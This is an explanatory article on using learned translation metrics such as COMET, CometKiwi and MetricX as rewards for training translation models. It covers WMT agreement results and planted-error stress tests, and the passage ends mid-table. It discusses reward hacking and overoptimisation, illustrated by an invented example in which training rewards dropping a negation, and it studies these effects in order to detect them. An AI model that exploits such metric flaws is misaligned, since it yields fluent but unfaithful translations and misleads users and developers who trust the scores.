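# Learned translation metrics such as COMET as training rewards, and how they fail

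## How a translation metric is trained and becomes a reward

A translation metric gives a machine translation a numerical score for quality. Researchers use metrics to compare translation systems without paying people to read every output. Older metrics count the words that an output shares with a human translation. Newer ones, called learned metrics, are neural networks trained on human ratings. They include COMET, CometKiwi, xCOMET, MetricX and BLEURT.

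Developers have since also used learned metrics as rewards. A language model produces translations, the metric scores them, and a training procedure makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers have to test whether a high score still indicates a good translation after this training. Machine translation is unusually well suited to such tests because the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has collected human ratings of competing systems since 2006.

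### Why counting words stopped working

BLEU, introduced in 2002, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference, a human translation of the same text. A later metric, chrF, does much the same with characters. Both are lexical metrics, and they can score a wrong translation above a good one. Suppose the reference is "The meeting was called off." The output "They cancelled the meeting" is a good translation but shares only two words with the reference, while "The meeting was not called off" contains every word of it and means the opposite.

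*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) argued that overlap scores respond only to lexical variation, so they cannot properly reward legitimate changes of wording or syntax. They also track human judgement worst when the competing systems are about equally good, as they usually were by then. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) observed that neural systems translated more freely than their predecessors. Work on evaluation had not kept pace. In 2019 the WMT news task drew 153 translation systems, while the parallel metrics task drew 24 entries, almost half of them adapted from another competition.

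### What human raters supply

A learned metric replaces the counting rule with a network trained on translations that people have already rated, so that it predicts the rating. Its predictions therefore depend on how those people rated the translations, and WMT has used several rating protocols.

In direct assessment (DA), a rater, usually not a professional translator, scores each translation from 0 to 100. The method is quick, and DA ratings are still the most abundant training data for metrics (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, 2024). They cover nearly 50 language pairs between 2015 and 2023 (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025). They are also noisy, because one rater may give 70 to a translation that another would give 85. Developers often correct for this by subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by that rater's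 standard deviation. This correction is not always enough. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) left out the 2021 ratings of translations into English because they made the metric worse, and most of the 2022 ones because the quality of the crowd workers' ratings was declining.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) requires much more of annotators. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set out in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, professional translators see the whole document and mark the errors in each segment (a sentence or short paragraph). They give each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and a severity. A major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor one adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to annotate scores 25. A translation with one major and two minor errors therefore scores 7, and a perfect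 one scores 0. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings against the power to tell systems apart.

The rating protocol greatly affects the result. For English to German in 2020, one of three human translations came last among ten entries in the regular WMT ratings. Professionals using MQM ranked it third, behind the other two human translations.

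MQM specialists are scarce, and for *Error Span Annotation* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues paid theirs double the usual hourly wage. They proposed a cheaper alternative, error span annotation (ESA). As in MQM, raters mark minor and major errors, but they don't categorize them. They then give an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors still in view. In an English-to-German trial, the median paragraph took 29 seconds under ESA and 38 under MQM. Under each protocol, about 95% of system pairs ranked in the same order as in WMT's original MQM campaign.

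The same trial showed that MQM annotations are inconsistent, which is a problem for anyone training a metric. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated MQM on translations that WMT had already annotated, their professional annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's had marked 3.37. Annotators who re-annotated the same documents two months later marked an overlapping error in only about 30% of cases. Such disagreement mostly averages out over many segments, which would explain why the system rankings still agreed so well, but a reward applies to one segment at a time.

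### COMET, step by step

COMET begins with a pretrained multilingual encoder, a network that turns a sentence into vectors (lists of numbers) that represent much of its meaning. The network learned to do this by filling in masked words in text from many languages. Rei and colleagues used XLM-RoBERTa, which encodes the source s, the output h (for "hypothesis") and the reference r separately.

The encoder has a stack of layers, and each layer gives every token (a word or piece of a word) its own vector. COMET takes a weighted mix of the layers, with weights that training adjusts, and then averages over the tokens. Each of the three texts ends up as a single vector. COMET joins these into one long vector:

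x = [h; r; h⊙s; h⊙r; |h−s|; |h−r|]

Here ⊙ and the bars denote the product and absolute difference of two vectors, both taken entry by entry. These products and differences help show where the output differs from the source or the reference. The source vector is not included on its own because adding it had almost no effect in early experiments.

The last component, the regressor, is a small feed-forward network that turns x into one number ŷ. Training minimises the squared error (ŷ − y)², where y is the human rating. The first pass over the data updates only the regressor. Later passes also update the encoder, at a lower learning rate so that it keeps what it learned in pretraining.

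No component of the metric checks whether the translation preserves numbers or negations. The score reflects them only to the extent that the vectors encode them and the regressor learned from the ratings to use that information.

The first COMET models were trained on different kinds of labels. One used MQM scores for 12,000 customer-support translations, and another used a measure of how much editing each of 173,000 translations had needed. COMET-22, a later version that many researchers treat as the default, predicts DA scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

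### How the other metrics differ

BLEURT differs from COMET mainly in that it ignores the source and takes only the output and the reference. The English encoder BERT processes the two together, and a single linear layer produces the score. Sellam and colleagues had few ratings to work with (5,360 for the 2017 test), so they first trained BLEURT on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs, made by damaging or paraphrasing Wikipedia sentences. The training targets for these pairs included older metrics such as BLEU. They worried about what they called quality drift, in which a metric fitted to the systems of 2015 may fail to tell apart the best systems of 2019. Optimising against a metric causes the same problem much faster, because the outputs change during the training run itself.

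CometKiwi is a quality estimation (QE) metric, which means it scores a translation from the source and output alone, without a reference. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, joined source and output into one sequence, so that the encoder could relate each word of one to each word of the other, and computed the score from the vector of the first token. They used references only during pretraining, as extra data. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, released versions up to about twenty times the size, trained on more than 940,000 rated translations in 38 language pairs.

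xCOMET accepts the output with the source, with the reference, or with both, and it also labels each token as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, turn those labels into an MQM-like score by adding 1 for each minor error, 5 for each major and 10 for each critical one, subtracting the total from 25 and dividing by 25, with a floor at zero. One major and two minor errors give (25 − 7)/25 = 0.72. When a reference is available, the final score is a weighted sum: 1/9 for the prediction from the source alone, 1/3 for the one from the reference, 1/3 for the one from both, and 2/9 for the score from the error labels. The source-only prediction thus counts for least.

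Google's MetricX became a hybrid in 2024, when Juraska and colleagues trained it on outputs paired with the source, the reference or both, so that one model could work as either a QE metric or a reference-based one. They hoped it would also learn to discount a poor reference. They trained it first on DA ratings, then on MQM ratings with some DA mixed in, and added artificial bad translations (empty, truncated or unrelated to the source) labelled with bad scores. The 2025 version is built on the language model Gemma 3, and its input includes the two languages and the type of rating wanted. MetricX scores measure errors, so lower is better, and a developer who uses one as a reward has to flip its sign.

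| Metric | Input beside the output | Pretrained model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT (2020) | reference | BERT | one score |
| COMET (2020) | source and reference | XLM-RoBERTa base | one score |
| CometKiwi (2022) | source | InfoXLM (550 million parameters) and others | score; word-level error tags in some versions |
| CometKiwi XL, XXL (2023) | source | XLM-R (3.5 and 10.7 billion) | one score |
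| xCOMET (2023) | source, reference or both | XLM-R (3.5 and 10.7 billion) | score and error spans |
| MetricX-24 | source, reference or both | mT5-XXL (13 billion) | error score from 0 to 25 |
| MetricX-25 | source, with or without reference | Gemma 3 (12 billion) | error score with no upper limit |

### Why developers use a metric as a reward

Chatbot developers who train on human preferences usually have to build a reward model first, by collecting human comparisons of outputs and fitting a network to predict which output people will prefer. Translation already has metrics trained on human annotations, and Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues point out in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) that such a metric can serve as the reward model directly. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) goes further and argues that metrics and reward models are the same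 kind of object, built by research communities that hardly cite each other.

Gehrmann ran the 2022 CometKiwi on a test for reward models that involves picking the translation human raters preferred from a difficult pair. On English to Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time and GPT-4o 80%, although CometKiwi has only 550 million parameters. On Chinese to English, CometKiwi was right 59% of the time and GPT-4o 77%. The comparison shows little more than that a small, old metric can be competitive at judging translations out of English.

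The simpler reason for using a metric is that human rating takes too long. Suppose a modest training run samples eight translations for each of 10,000 paragraphs. At the 38 seconds per translation that Kocmi and colleagues measured for MQM, professionals would need about 840 hours for one round of rating, and the ratings would be out of date after the next model update. A metric can score each new set of translations on the same hardware as the training.

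QE metrics also let developers train on source-language text alone. Conventional training raises the probability of a reference translation word by word, so it needs parallel text, which is scarce for most languages and often of poor quality. A reference-based reward can score any output, but it still depends on a sound reference. Ramos and colleagues suggested that QE metrics might make it possible to train translation systems without parallel data. However, a QE reward doesn't compare the output with a human translation, so it can't penalize the output for falling short of one.

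### Six ways for a metric to steer a model

The mildest way to use a metric in training is data filtering. The developer scores an existing collection of sentence pairs with a QE metric, discards the low-scoring pairs and trains on the rest as usual. The metric only selects which existing translations the model learns to imitate.

A metric can also act after training, when the model translates. In reranking, the model generates N candidates and a QE metric picks the one with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding does this with a reference-based metric, even though no reference exists at that point. Each candidate y serves in turn as the output, the sampled candidates y₁ to y_N stand in for references, and the winner is

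ŷ = argmax over y of (1/N) Σⱼ u(yⱼ, y)

where u is the metric's score for y against yⱼ. The method favours a translation that the metric finds close to most of the others. It is expensive: with 100 candidates, reranking takes 100 runs of the metric and MBR about 10,000. Neither method changes the model's weights.

Fine-tuning on the best of k samples, as in RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), builds the metric's selection into the model's weights. The model generates k translations of each source, the metric scores them, and the developer trains the model on the highest-scoring one as though it were a reference. The fine-tuned model can then generate the next batch.

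Preference pairs use the loser as well. The metric designates a higher-scoring output y⁺ and a lower-scoring one y⁻, and an algorithm such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here x is the source, π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to output y, π₀ is the model before this training, σ is the logistic function (which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1), and β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to π₀. The loss falls as the model raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. In this basic form, the metric is used only to rank the two outputs, so a score gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 0.5.

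The remaining two methods work on the reward itself. Their common aim is to maximise

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

that is, the average reward r over source texts x and over outputs y that the model, with weights θ, generates for them. (With a reference-based metric, r depends on the reference too.) An invented example shows what this involves. The source is the German sentence "Der Zug fährt heute nicht", and the model can produce just four translations.

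| Output | Probability | Metric score r | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train is not running today. | 0.2 | 0.90 | +1.07 |
| The train is running today. | 0.3 | 0.80 | +0.53 |
| The train does not drive today. | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Today train not. | 0.1 | 0.40 | −1.60 |

The expected reward is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.74. The example metric is flawed because it gives 0.80 to the second output, which omits the "not" and so reverses the source's meaning.

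Minimum risk training is the older method. It turns the reward into a risk, for instance Δ(y) = 1 − r(x, y), and minimises the expected risk over a set S of sampled outputs:

L(θ) = Σ_{y∈S} Q(y|x) Δ(y), with Q(y|x) = p(y|x)^α / Σ_{y′∈S} p(y′|x)^α

In these formulas, p is the model's probability for an output, and the exponent α controls how sharp or flat the weighting over the set is. With α = 1, the expected risk in the example is 0.26. The gradient raises the probability of each output whose risk is below that average, such as "The train is running today" (0.20), and lowers the probability of the others, including the clumsy but correct "The train does not drive today" (0.30).

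GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning that many developers of language models now use. For each source the model generates a group of G outputs, and each output gets an advantage, its reward relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If the four outputs above form one group, the mean is 0.70, the standard deviation is 0.187, and the last column shows the advantages. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much a single update can change the model, and developers commonly add a penalty for drifting from the original model. Older methods such as PPO, which Ramos and colleagues used, train a second network to estimate how good an average output would be. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

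Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages in a group whose scores all lie within 0.01 of one another as large as those in a group whose scores span half the scale. When every candidate is decent, score differences too small to mean anything to a human rater therefore affect training as much as large ones.

### Overoptimisation and Goodhart's law

In the example, the model's expected reward rises as it learns to drop a negation. This is called reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the reward and scores highly with bad output. It involves no intention, since training reinforces whatever scores above the average. Translation researchers met the problem before learned metrics existed. Gehrmann recounts that models trained with word overlap as the reward produced text that scored well but was not fluent, and that developers patched the reward by hand or mixed in ordinary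 training. According to Gehrmann, the move to metrics of meaning greatly reduced this behaviour.

Overoptimisation occurs when further training keeps raising the reward while real quality falls. The standard source is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which treats it as a special case of reward hacking. Gao and colleagues optimised language models against a learned reward model and tracked a second, "gold" score. The reward kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then declined. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, points out that the gold score came from another fixed model that stood in for human labels. The experiment therefore shows the reward diverging from the standard it was built to imitate, but not how soon it would diverge from the judgement of human readers.

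Both ideas fall under Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Gao and colleagues trace the modern wording to Hoskin in 1996 and the underlying idea to Campbell in 1969 and Goodhart in 1975. Developers fit a translation metric mostly to outputs that ordinary systems submitted to WMT, and among those outputs, translations with high scores tend to be good. But optimisation searches for high scores wherever they occur, including among outputs unlike any that a rater scored.

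How far the search can go depends on the method. Reranking chooses among N candidates from the unmodified model, so its output can be no worse than the worst of them. Minimum risk training and GRPO change the model and then draw new candidates from it, so the search can move a little further at every step. The reward rises whether translation quality improves or declines, so the reward curve doesn't show when quality peaks. Gao and colleagues used a gold model to find that peak. In translation, the separate measure of quality has to come from human raters or from a metric with different flaws.

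## How well the metrics agree with human judges

Developers adopted learned metrics as rewards largely because the metrics had agreed well with human ratings. Every year WMT's organisers run dozens of metrics on translations that people have rated and measure how often each metric agrees with the raters. An ensemble of xCOMET models won this comparison in 2023, and MetricX-24 and xCOMET shared first place in 2024. In 2025 the organisers made the test harder, and the learned metrics fell behind much simpler ones.

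### System-level and segment-level agreement

System-level agreement is about ranking whole translation systems. Each system gets two averages over the test set, one of its human ratings and one of its metric scores. Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that both averages put in the same order. An invented example:

| System | Average human rating | Average metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 0.86 |
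| B | 81 | 0.87 |
| C | 74 | 0.83 |
| D | 65 | 0.79 |

Four systems make six pairs. The metric puts five pairs in the same order as the raters and reverses only A and B, so its pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

This measure treats every reversal alike, although the raters hardly distinguished A from B. Since 2024 WMT has used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which takes uncertainty into account. A significance test on the human ratings gives each pair a value p_h, which is close to 0 if the first system is clearly better, close to 1 if the second is, and near 0.5 if the ratings can't separate them. The same test on the metric scores gives p_m, and the pair earns a credit of

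1 − |p_h − p_m|

If p_h is 0.30 and p_m is 0.60 for A and B, the pair scores 0.70 instead of 0. With full credit for the other five pairs, SPA is 5.7/6 = 0.95.

WMT measures segment-level agreement on pairs of translations of the same source segment. A pair counts as correct when the metric and the rater score the same translation higher, or when both rate the two as tied. Learned metrics almost never give two translations the same score, so the organisers treat any difference below a threshold as a tie and choose the threshold that maximises each metric's accuracy.

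Segment-level agreement with human judges matters more for a reward than system-level agreement, because a reward scores one segment at a time. GRPO, for example, helps only if the metric ranks translations of the same source roughly correctly.

### The WMT25 results

The 2025 test covered 16 language pairs, many of them new to WMT (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). The organisers selected source texts for difficulty, in segments as long as a paragraph, and used output from about 20 translation systems per pair. Annotators rated the translations with ESA for 14 pairs and with MQM for the other two. The organisers tested 48 evaluators, including 12 general-purpose language models that they prompted for a score.

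The evaluation also included two controls. Sentinel-src predicts a rating from the source text alone, and sentinel-cand predicts one from the translation alone. Neither can check whether the translation is accurate, so a useful metric should beat both. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references.

| Evaluator | Method | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
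| GPT-4.1 | prompted language model, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | prompted reasoning model (OpenAI o3), with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | prompted language model, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of word vectors to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | characters shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | word sequences shared with the reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
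| MetricX-25 | learned metric | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | learned metric, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| sentinel-cand | control, translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | learned metric, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| sentinel-src | control, source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Language models were the best at ranking translation systems. On single segments, the top three metrics were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, none of which was trained on human ratings. YiSi-1 and BERTScore both compare word vectors with the reference. Most of the prompted language models did badly on segments, perhaps because they give many translations the same score. TASER-Ref, which uses the reference, did well at both levels.

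At the segment level, COMET-22 agreed with the raters on 54% of pairs, while picking a winner at random for every pair would agree on about 40%. The random figure follows from the result for Sentinel-src, which gives every translation of a segment the same score and so calls every pair a tie. Its 0.193 is therefore the share of pairs that the raters tied, and a random pick would be right on half of the rest. Individual ratings are noisy, so even an ideal metric would fall well short of 100%, but COMET-22's segment-level scores are still a weak signal to train on.

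CometKiwi's result is the most worrying for anyone using it as a reward, because it ranked systems hardly better than chance and scored below sentinel-cand, which has no access to the source, at both levels.

Lavie and colleagues had not expected the older metrics to do so well. They suggest several possible causes, including difficult source texts, longer and therefore fewer segments, and a wider range of languages and translation quality. They reran the system-level comparison with ordinary pairwise accuracy instead of SPA and got nearly the same ranking of metrics, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the older metrics' strong results.

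The same findings paper estimates how large a metric gain has to be to be meaningful. When two systems differ by 0.0041 on COMET-22, there is an 80% chance that the difference is statistically significant on the metric's own scores. For an 80% chance that the human ratings also differ significantly, the gap has to be about 0.017, four times as large. For CometKiwi, the two thresholds are 0.0046 and 0.048. A CometKiwi gain of 0.01 from training is therefore probably statistically significant, but it is poor evidence of an improvement that raters would notice.

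### Uneven results across languages

The averages hide very large differences between language pairs. The table below shows SPA against the second set of human ratings for English to Icelandic, where almost every metric did well, and English to Egyptian Arabic.

| Evaluator | Icelandic | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.944 | 0.847 |
| BERTScore | 0.856 | 0.870 |
| COMET-22 | 0.869 | 0.628 |
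| MetricX-25 | 0.878 | 0.330 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.741 | 0.102 |

An SPA of 0.102 means that CometKiwi ranked the Arabic systems in nearly the reverse of the human order, probably because many systems produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety the task required. Raters penalized this severely, but CometKiwi's input doesn't specify the variety, so fluent Standard Arabic can score very well. BERTScore, by contrast, compared the outputs with an Egyptian reference.

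Lavie and colleagues also tested whether evaluators could identify catastrophic translations, those that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. In Serbian, where some systems wrote in the Latin script instead of Cyrillic, a second human annotator identified them with an F1 score of 86%. (F1 combines the share of catastrophic translations that were flagged with the share of flags that were correct.) GPT-4.1 reached 74%, CometKiwi 55%, MetricX-25 49% and COMET-22 42%. The automatic filter that chose systems for human evaluation had also failed to flag these translations.

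Agreement is even lower for African languages. One team contributed 12,768 human ratings in 11 language pairs, and most metrics' correlations with them were below 0.4 (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none). For Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, correlations dropped to around 0.1. Across all 11 pairs, chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained metric. Developers working on such languages have the least reason to trust a reward that needs no parallel text, although they would gain the most from one.

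Metrics that use reference translations agree less with human judges when the references are poor. Lavie and colleagues compared three language pairs in which human raters ranked the reference translation in the middle, below several machine systems, with pairs in which the reference ranked first. With the poorer references, system-level agreement with the raters was lower by 0.163 for YiSi-1 and 0.152 for chrF, but by only 0.043 for COMET-22. This is an advantage of learned metrics over lexical ones when references are unreliable.

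### The 2026 task

WMT changed the test again for its conference in Budapest in late October 2026. The announced task covers 21 language pairs and adds an exercise in deciding whether a segment is free of errors and can be used without human checking (WMT, 2026). The references are edited machine translations or synthetically generated, whereas professionals produced the 2025 references by translating from scratch. The human ratings use a new protocol, contrastive ESA, in which annotators evaluate several translations at once. Garland and Berger (2026), who describe their entry in *Pterodactyl*, point out that no one could know in advance whether these ratings would differ from ordinary ESA ratings. Scores from 2025 and 2026 are therefore not directly comparable.

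The organisers state their main result in the subtitle of their findings paper, which *Hy-MT3* (2026), a Tencent report on translation models, cites as "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". This is a change from 2025, when the prompted models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached an SPA of only 0.53 to 0.67. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, supports the result. They prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to produce a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation in one pass, and at the system level these models agreed with human raters better than traditional neural metrics did. Small evaluators are useful for training because a reward has to score every sampled output. However, an evaluator that ranks systems well can still score single segments poorly, as the 2025 results for GPT-4.1 show.

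### Unseen domains

Most learned metrics were trained and tested on WMT data, much of it news. It is difficult to establish whether they work equally well on other kinds of text, because earlier studies tended to change the translation systems or the annotators along with the domain. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) kept both fixed in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*. They collected 18,800 error-span annotations for six translation systems and three language pairs, covering news and two technical domains absent from the metrics' training data. Within each language pair, the same annotators worked on every domain.

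The metrics' segment-level agreement with individual annotators reached 0.69 and did not fall much outside news. This doesn't show that they perform equally well across domains, because agreement with a human rater also depends on how consistent the raters are, which varies by domain. As a hypothetical example, suppose a metric agrees with annotators at 0.65 in both news and chemistry, while annotators agree with one another at 0.70 in news and 0.85 in chemistry. The metric is then 0.05 below human agreement in news and 0.20 below it in chemistry.

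Schmidt and colleagues found that metrics agreed with human annotators less than the annotators agreed with each other. Averaging several annotations removed some of the noise in the human judgments and raised agreement among annotators by up to 0.11. After this averaging, the metrics reached 0.78 to 0.83 on the chemistry text, compared with 0.96 for the human annotators. Researchers usually report only the metric's agreement, which would not have shown this gap. Schmidt and colleagues recommend always reporting the agreement among annotators alongside it.

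### Equal errors, unequal scores

Researchers who evaluate a multilingual model usually average its metric scores over all its languages, which assumes that a given score means the same quality in each. *XQ-MEval* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. The source sentence says that someone doubts whether diabetes can be cured. Three translations, one into Chinese and two into German, each contain one major error, such as "a cold" in place of "diabetes". MQM deducts five points from each, but COMET scored the German translations 85.62 and 86.17 and the Chinese one 94.42.

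To test this systematically, Liu and colleagues needed translations of known and equal quality in many languages. They started from 102 English sentences with careful human translations into nine languages, and had GPT-4o insert major errors one at a time, either by adding text or by omitting, mistranslating or not translating part of the sentence. Native speakers removed the unsuitable errors. Combining up to five of the remaining errors in a sentence gave translations at six quality levels, from perfect to a loss of 25 MQM points. They used these translations to assemble artificial translation systems whose true scores they knew in advance.

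Systems of equal quality received different scores in different languages. The scores also fell at different rates as errors accumulated, so subtracting a constant for each language would not make them comparable. Liu and colleagues propose normalising the scores within each language before averaging them, which made the comparison fairer.

They also measured agreement with the known quality using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Over nine languages, COMET reached 0.89 at the system level and 0.42 on individual translations, and CometKiwi reached 0.90 and 0.44. CometKiwi did much better here than at WMT25, but this test was easier because every error was major and appeared in an otherwise flawless human translation, which is rarely the case in output from real systems.

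How much the bias affects training depends on the method. GRPO normalises the scores for each source, so a uniformly higher or more stretched scale in one language mostly cancels out. The bias affects data filtering more, because using one cutoff for every language may discard good Chinese translations while keeping flawed German ones.

### Metrics and general reward models

General-purpose language models now rank translation systems better than learned metrics do, so a developer might use one as the reward instead. It is less clear that they judge single translations better. In the test of difficult translation pairs described earlier, Gehrmann found CometKiwi ahead of GPT-4o on English to Chinese and well behind it on Chinese to English. The pattern was the same for German. On English to German, CometKiwi agreed with raters' preferences 68% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4o and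 69% for Aya Expanse, an open model with 32 billion parameters. On German to English, CometKiwi agreed 59% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. The WMT25 results fit this reasonably well, with GPT-4.1 and CometKiwi almost level on single segments (0.489 and 0.484).

Gehrmann's other experiment compared automatic judgements of whether an article supports a given summary with a large collection of human judgements. A metric trained on such judgements correlated at 0.59 with the raters, while the best prompted language model reached 0.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, although human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features of the text. If so, they are likely to make the same mistakes, which makes a second language model a weaker check on the first than it appears.

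Gehrmann's conclusion that general models still lag behind dedicated metrics on specialised tasks is too strong for translation, given CometKiwi's results on translations into English and at WMT25. But the experiments show that a developer shouldn't assume the larger model gives the better reward.

### Agreement on ordinary output

Every figure so far measures how well a metric agrees with raters on a particular set of translations, most of which came from systems that nobody had tuned to the metric, so the figures are limited evidence of how the metric would work as a reward. If ordinary systems drop a negation once in a thousand sentences, a metric that misses the omission, like the one in the train example, will agree with raters almost as well as one that catches it. It can do very well at WMT and still fail as a reward once training makes the omission common.

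WMT25 offers a partial test of whether metrics agree less with human judges when systems have been tuned to metrics, because some of the competing translation systems had been. Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level analysis without those systems, keeping mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and MetricX-25's rose from 0.711 to 0.756. The SPA of YiSi-1, chrF and GPT-4.1, which developers are less likely to have optimised for, hardly changed. COMET-22's gap behind YiSi-1 shrank from 0.082 to 0.019, so the tuned systems seem to account for most of it. They account for much less of CometKiwi's gap, since its SPA rose only from 0.526 to 0.551.

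Sentinel-cand, the control that receives only the translation, had the largest gain, 0.112. This may mean that tuning had produced text that looks good by itself, whether or not it matches the source.

Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. The same concern applies when a system uses a metric to choose between candidate translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) ranked systems by automatic metrics alone. It cautioned that this ranking might favour systems that use reranking or MBR decoding, and said that the later human ranking would replace it.

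A larger test set reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a metric's systematic bias towards one system. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, correct for this bias by adding human ratings of a small sample. In its simplest form, the method takes the metric's estimate of the difference between two systems and adds the human estimate minus the metric's estimate on the rated sample. Suppose a metric puts a tuned system 3 points ahead over 5,000 segments. On a further 200 segments that people have also rated, the metric puts it 3.2 points ahead and the raters only 0.5. The corrected lead is 3 + (0.5 − 3.2) = 0.3 points. The correction holds only for the outputs that the sample represents. Another round of training changes both the outputs and the size of the metric's error, so the raters would have to score a new sample.

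## What the metrics miss when errors are planted in translations

Comparing a metric with human raters is slow, and it covers only the mistakes that existing systems make. A faster test is to alter a translation on purpose and check that the score falls if the change ruins the translation and stays the same if the change doesn't affect quality. Nobody has to rate the result, because the researcher knows in advance how the two versions compare.

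WMT has included such tests in its metrics competition since 2022 and invited another round in 2026. Research teams write examples meant to make the metrics fail, the organisers add them to the main test data, and the teams analyse the resulting scores. After the 2025 round, Lavie and colleagues named four major weaknesses: fluent but irrelevant text, gender bias, unstable scores on very poor output, and low-resource languages.

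### Empty, irrelevant and nonsensical output

An empty line preserves none of the source's meaning, so it should score 0 under direct assessment. Zouhar and colleagues replaced all of one system's translations from the 2023 WMT test with empty lines and scored them with COMET-22 and the 2022 CometKiwi. They also scored fluent human sentences unrelated to the source, and the same sentences with their words shuffled. The table gives the average scores for English to German (558 segments) and German to English (550).

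| Output | COMET-22, into German | COMET-22, into English | CometKiwi, into German | CometKiwi, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real translation | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| Empty line | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.315 | 0.537 |
| Unrelated fluent sentence | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| The same, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.307 |

All the bad output scored well below the real translations, but none of it scored near 0. An unrelated sentence is useless to the reader in any word order, yet shuffling the words lowered the scores further, so fluency alone raises the score somewhat on both metrics.

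Averages can hide individual failures. Across eight language pairs, 21 of 12,861 real translations scored lower on COMET-22 than an empty line did for the same source. On CometKiwi, 25 did, including eight of the 550 German-to-English segments. Some of these translations may have been very bad, but the empty line's score also varied from one source sentence to the next, which is harder to justify. The metrics have evidently learned which sources tend to get good ratings, which is the only information the control metric sentinel-src uses.

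Zouhar and colleagues recommend a rule that sets the score of any empty output to 0, and a developer can use the same rule in a reward. They thought their advice might also apply to other neural metrics such as MetricX-23, but they tested only COMET models.

Other researchers have since run small tests on newer metrics. *MSLC24* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2024) reported inconsistent scores on empty strings and on text in the wrong language. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested five new metrics on Japanese to Chinese. One test paired an empty source and an empty reference, for which any output is wrong, with 40 invented outputs: ten punctuation marks, ten words, ten phrases and ten longer segments. One metric, a prompted version of Gemma 3, gave all 40 its lowest score. Two others, Polycand-2 and UvA-MT, gave higher scores to longer strings, and some of the longest scored near the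 middle of the range for real WMT systems.

Knowles and colleagues also saved the output of translation models early in training, when it was mostly nonsense, and later, when it was mediocre. This gave them six systems whose order of quality was roughly known. CometKiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT all had some trouble ranking the worst of them, and UvA-MT scored the nonsense about as high as the output of systems competing at WMT. UvA-MT's score is the average likelihood that a language model assigns to the output, so the nonsense may have scored well because it was repetitive and therefore easy to predict. Knowles and colleagues warn that such a metric could misdirect a model's training in the early stages. The risk is smaller when training starts from a language model that already translates well.

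### The wrong language

COMET-22 has no input that specifies the target language. The reference is in that language, but the encoder tends to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors across languages. To find out how much this matters, Zouhar and colleagues took one system's translations of the same 2,075 English segments into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese and swapped them between languages. The scores below are COMET-22 averages.

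| Language requested | Correct language | Wrong language | Unrelated sentence in the correct language |
|---|---|---|---|
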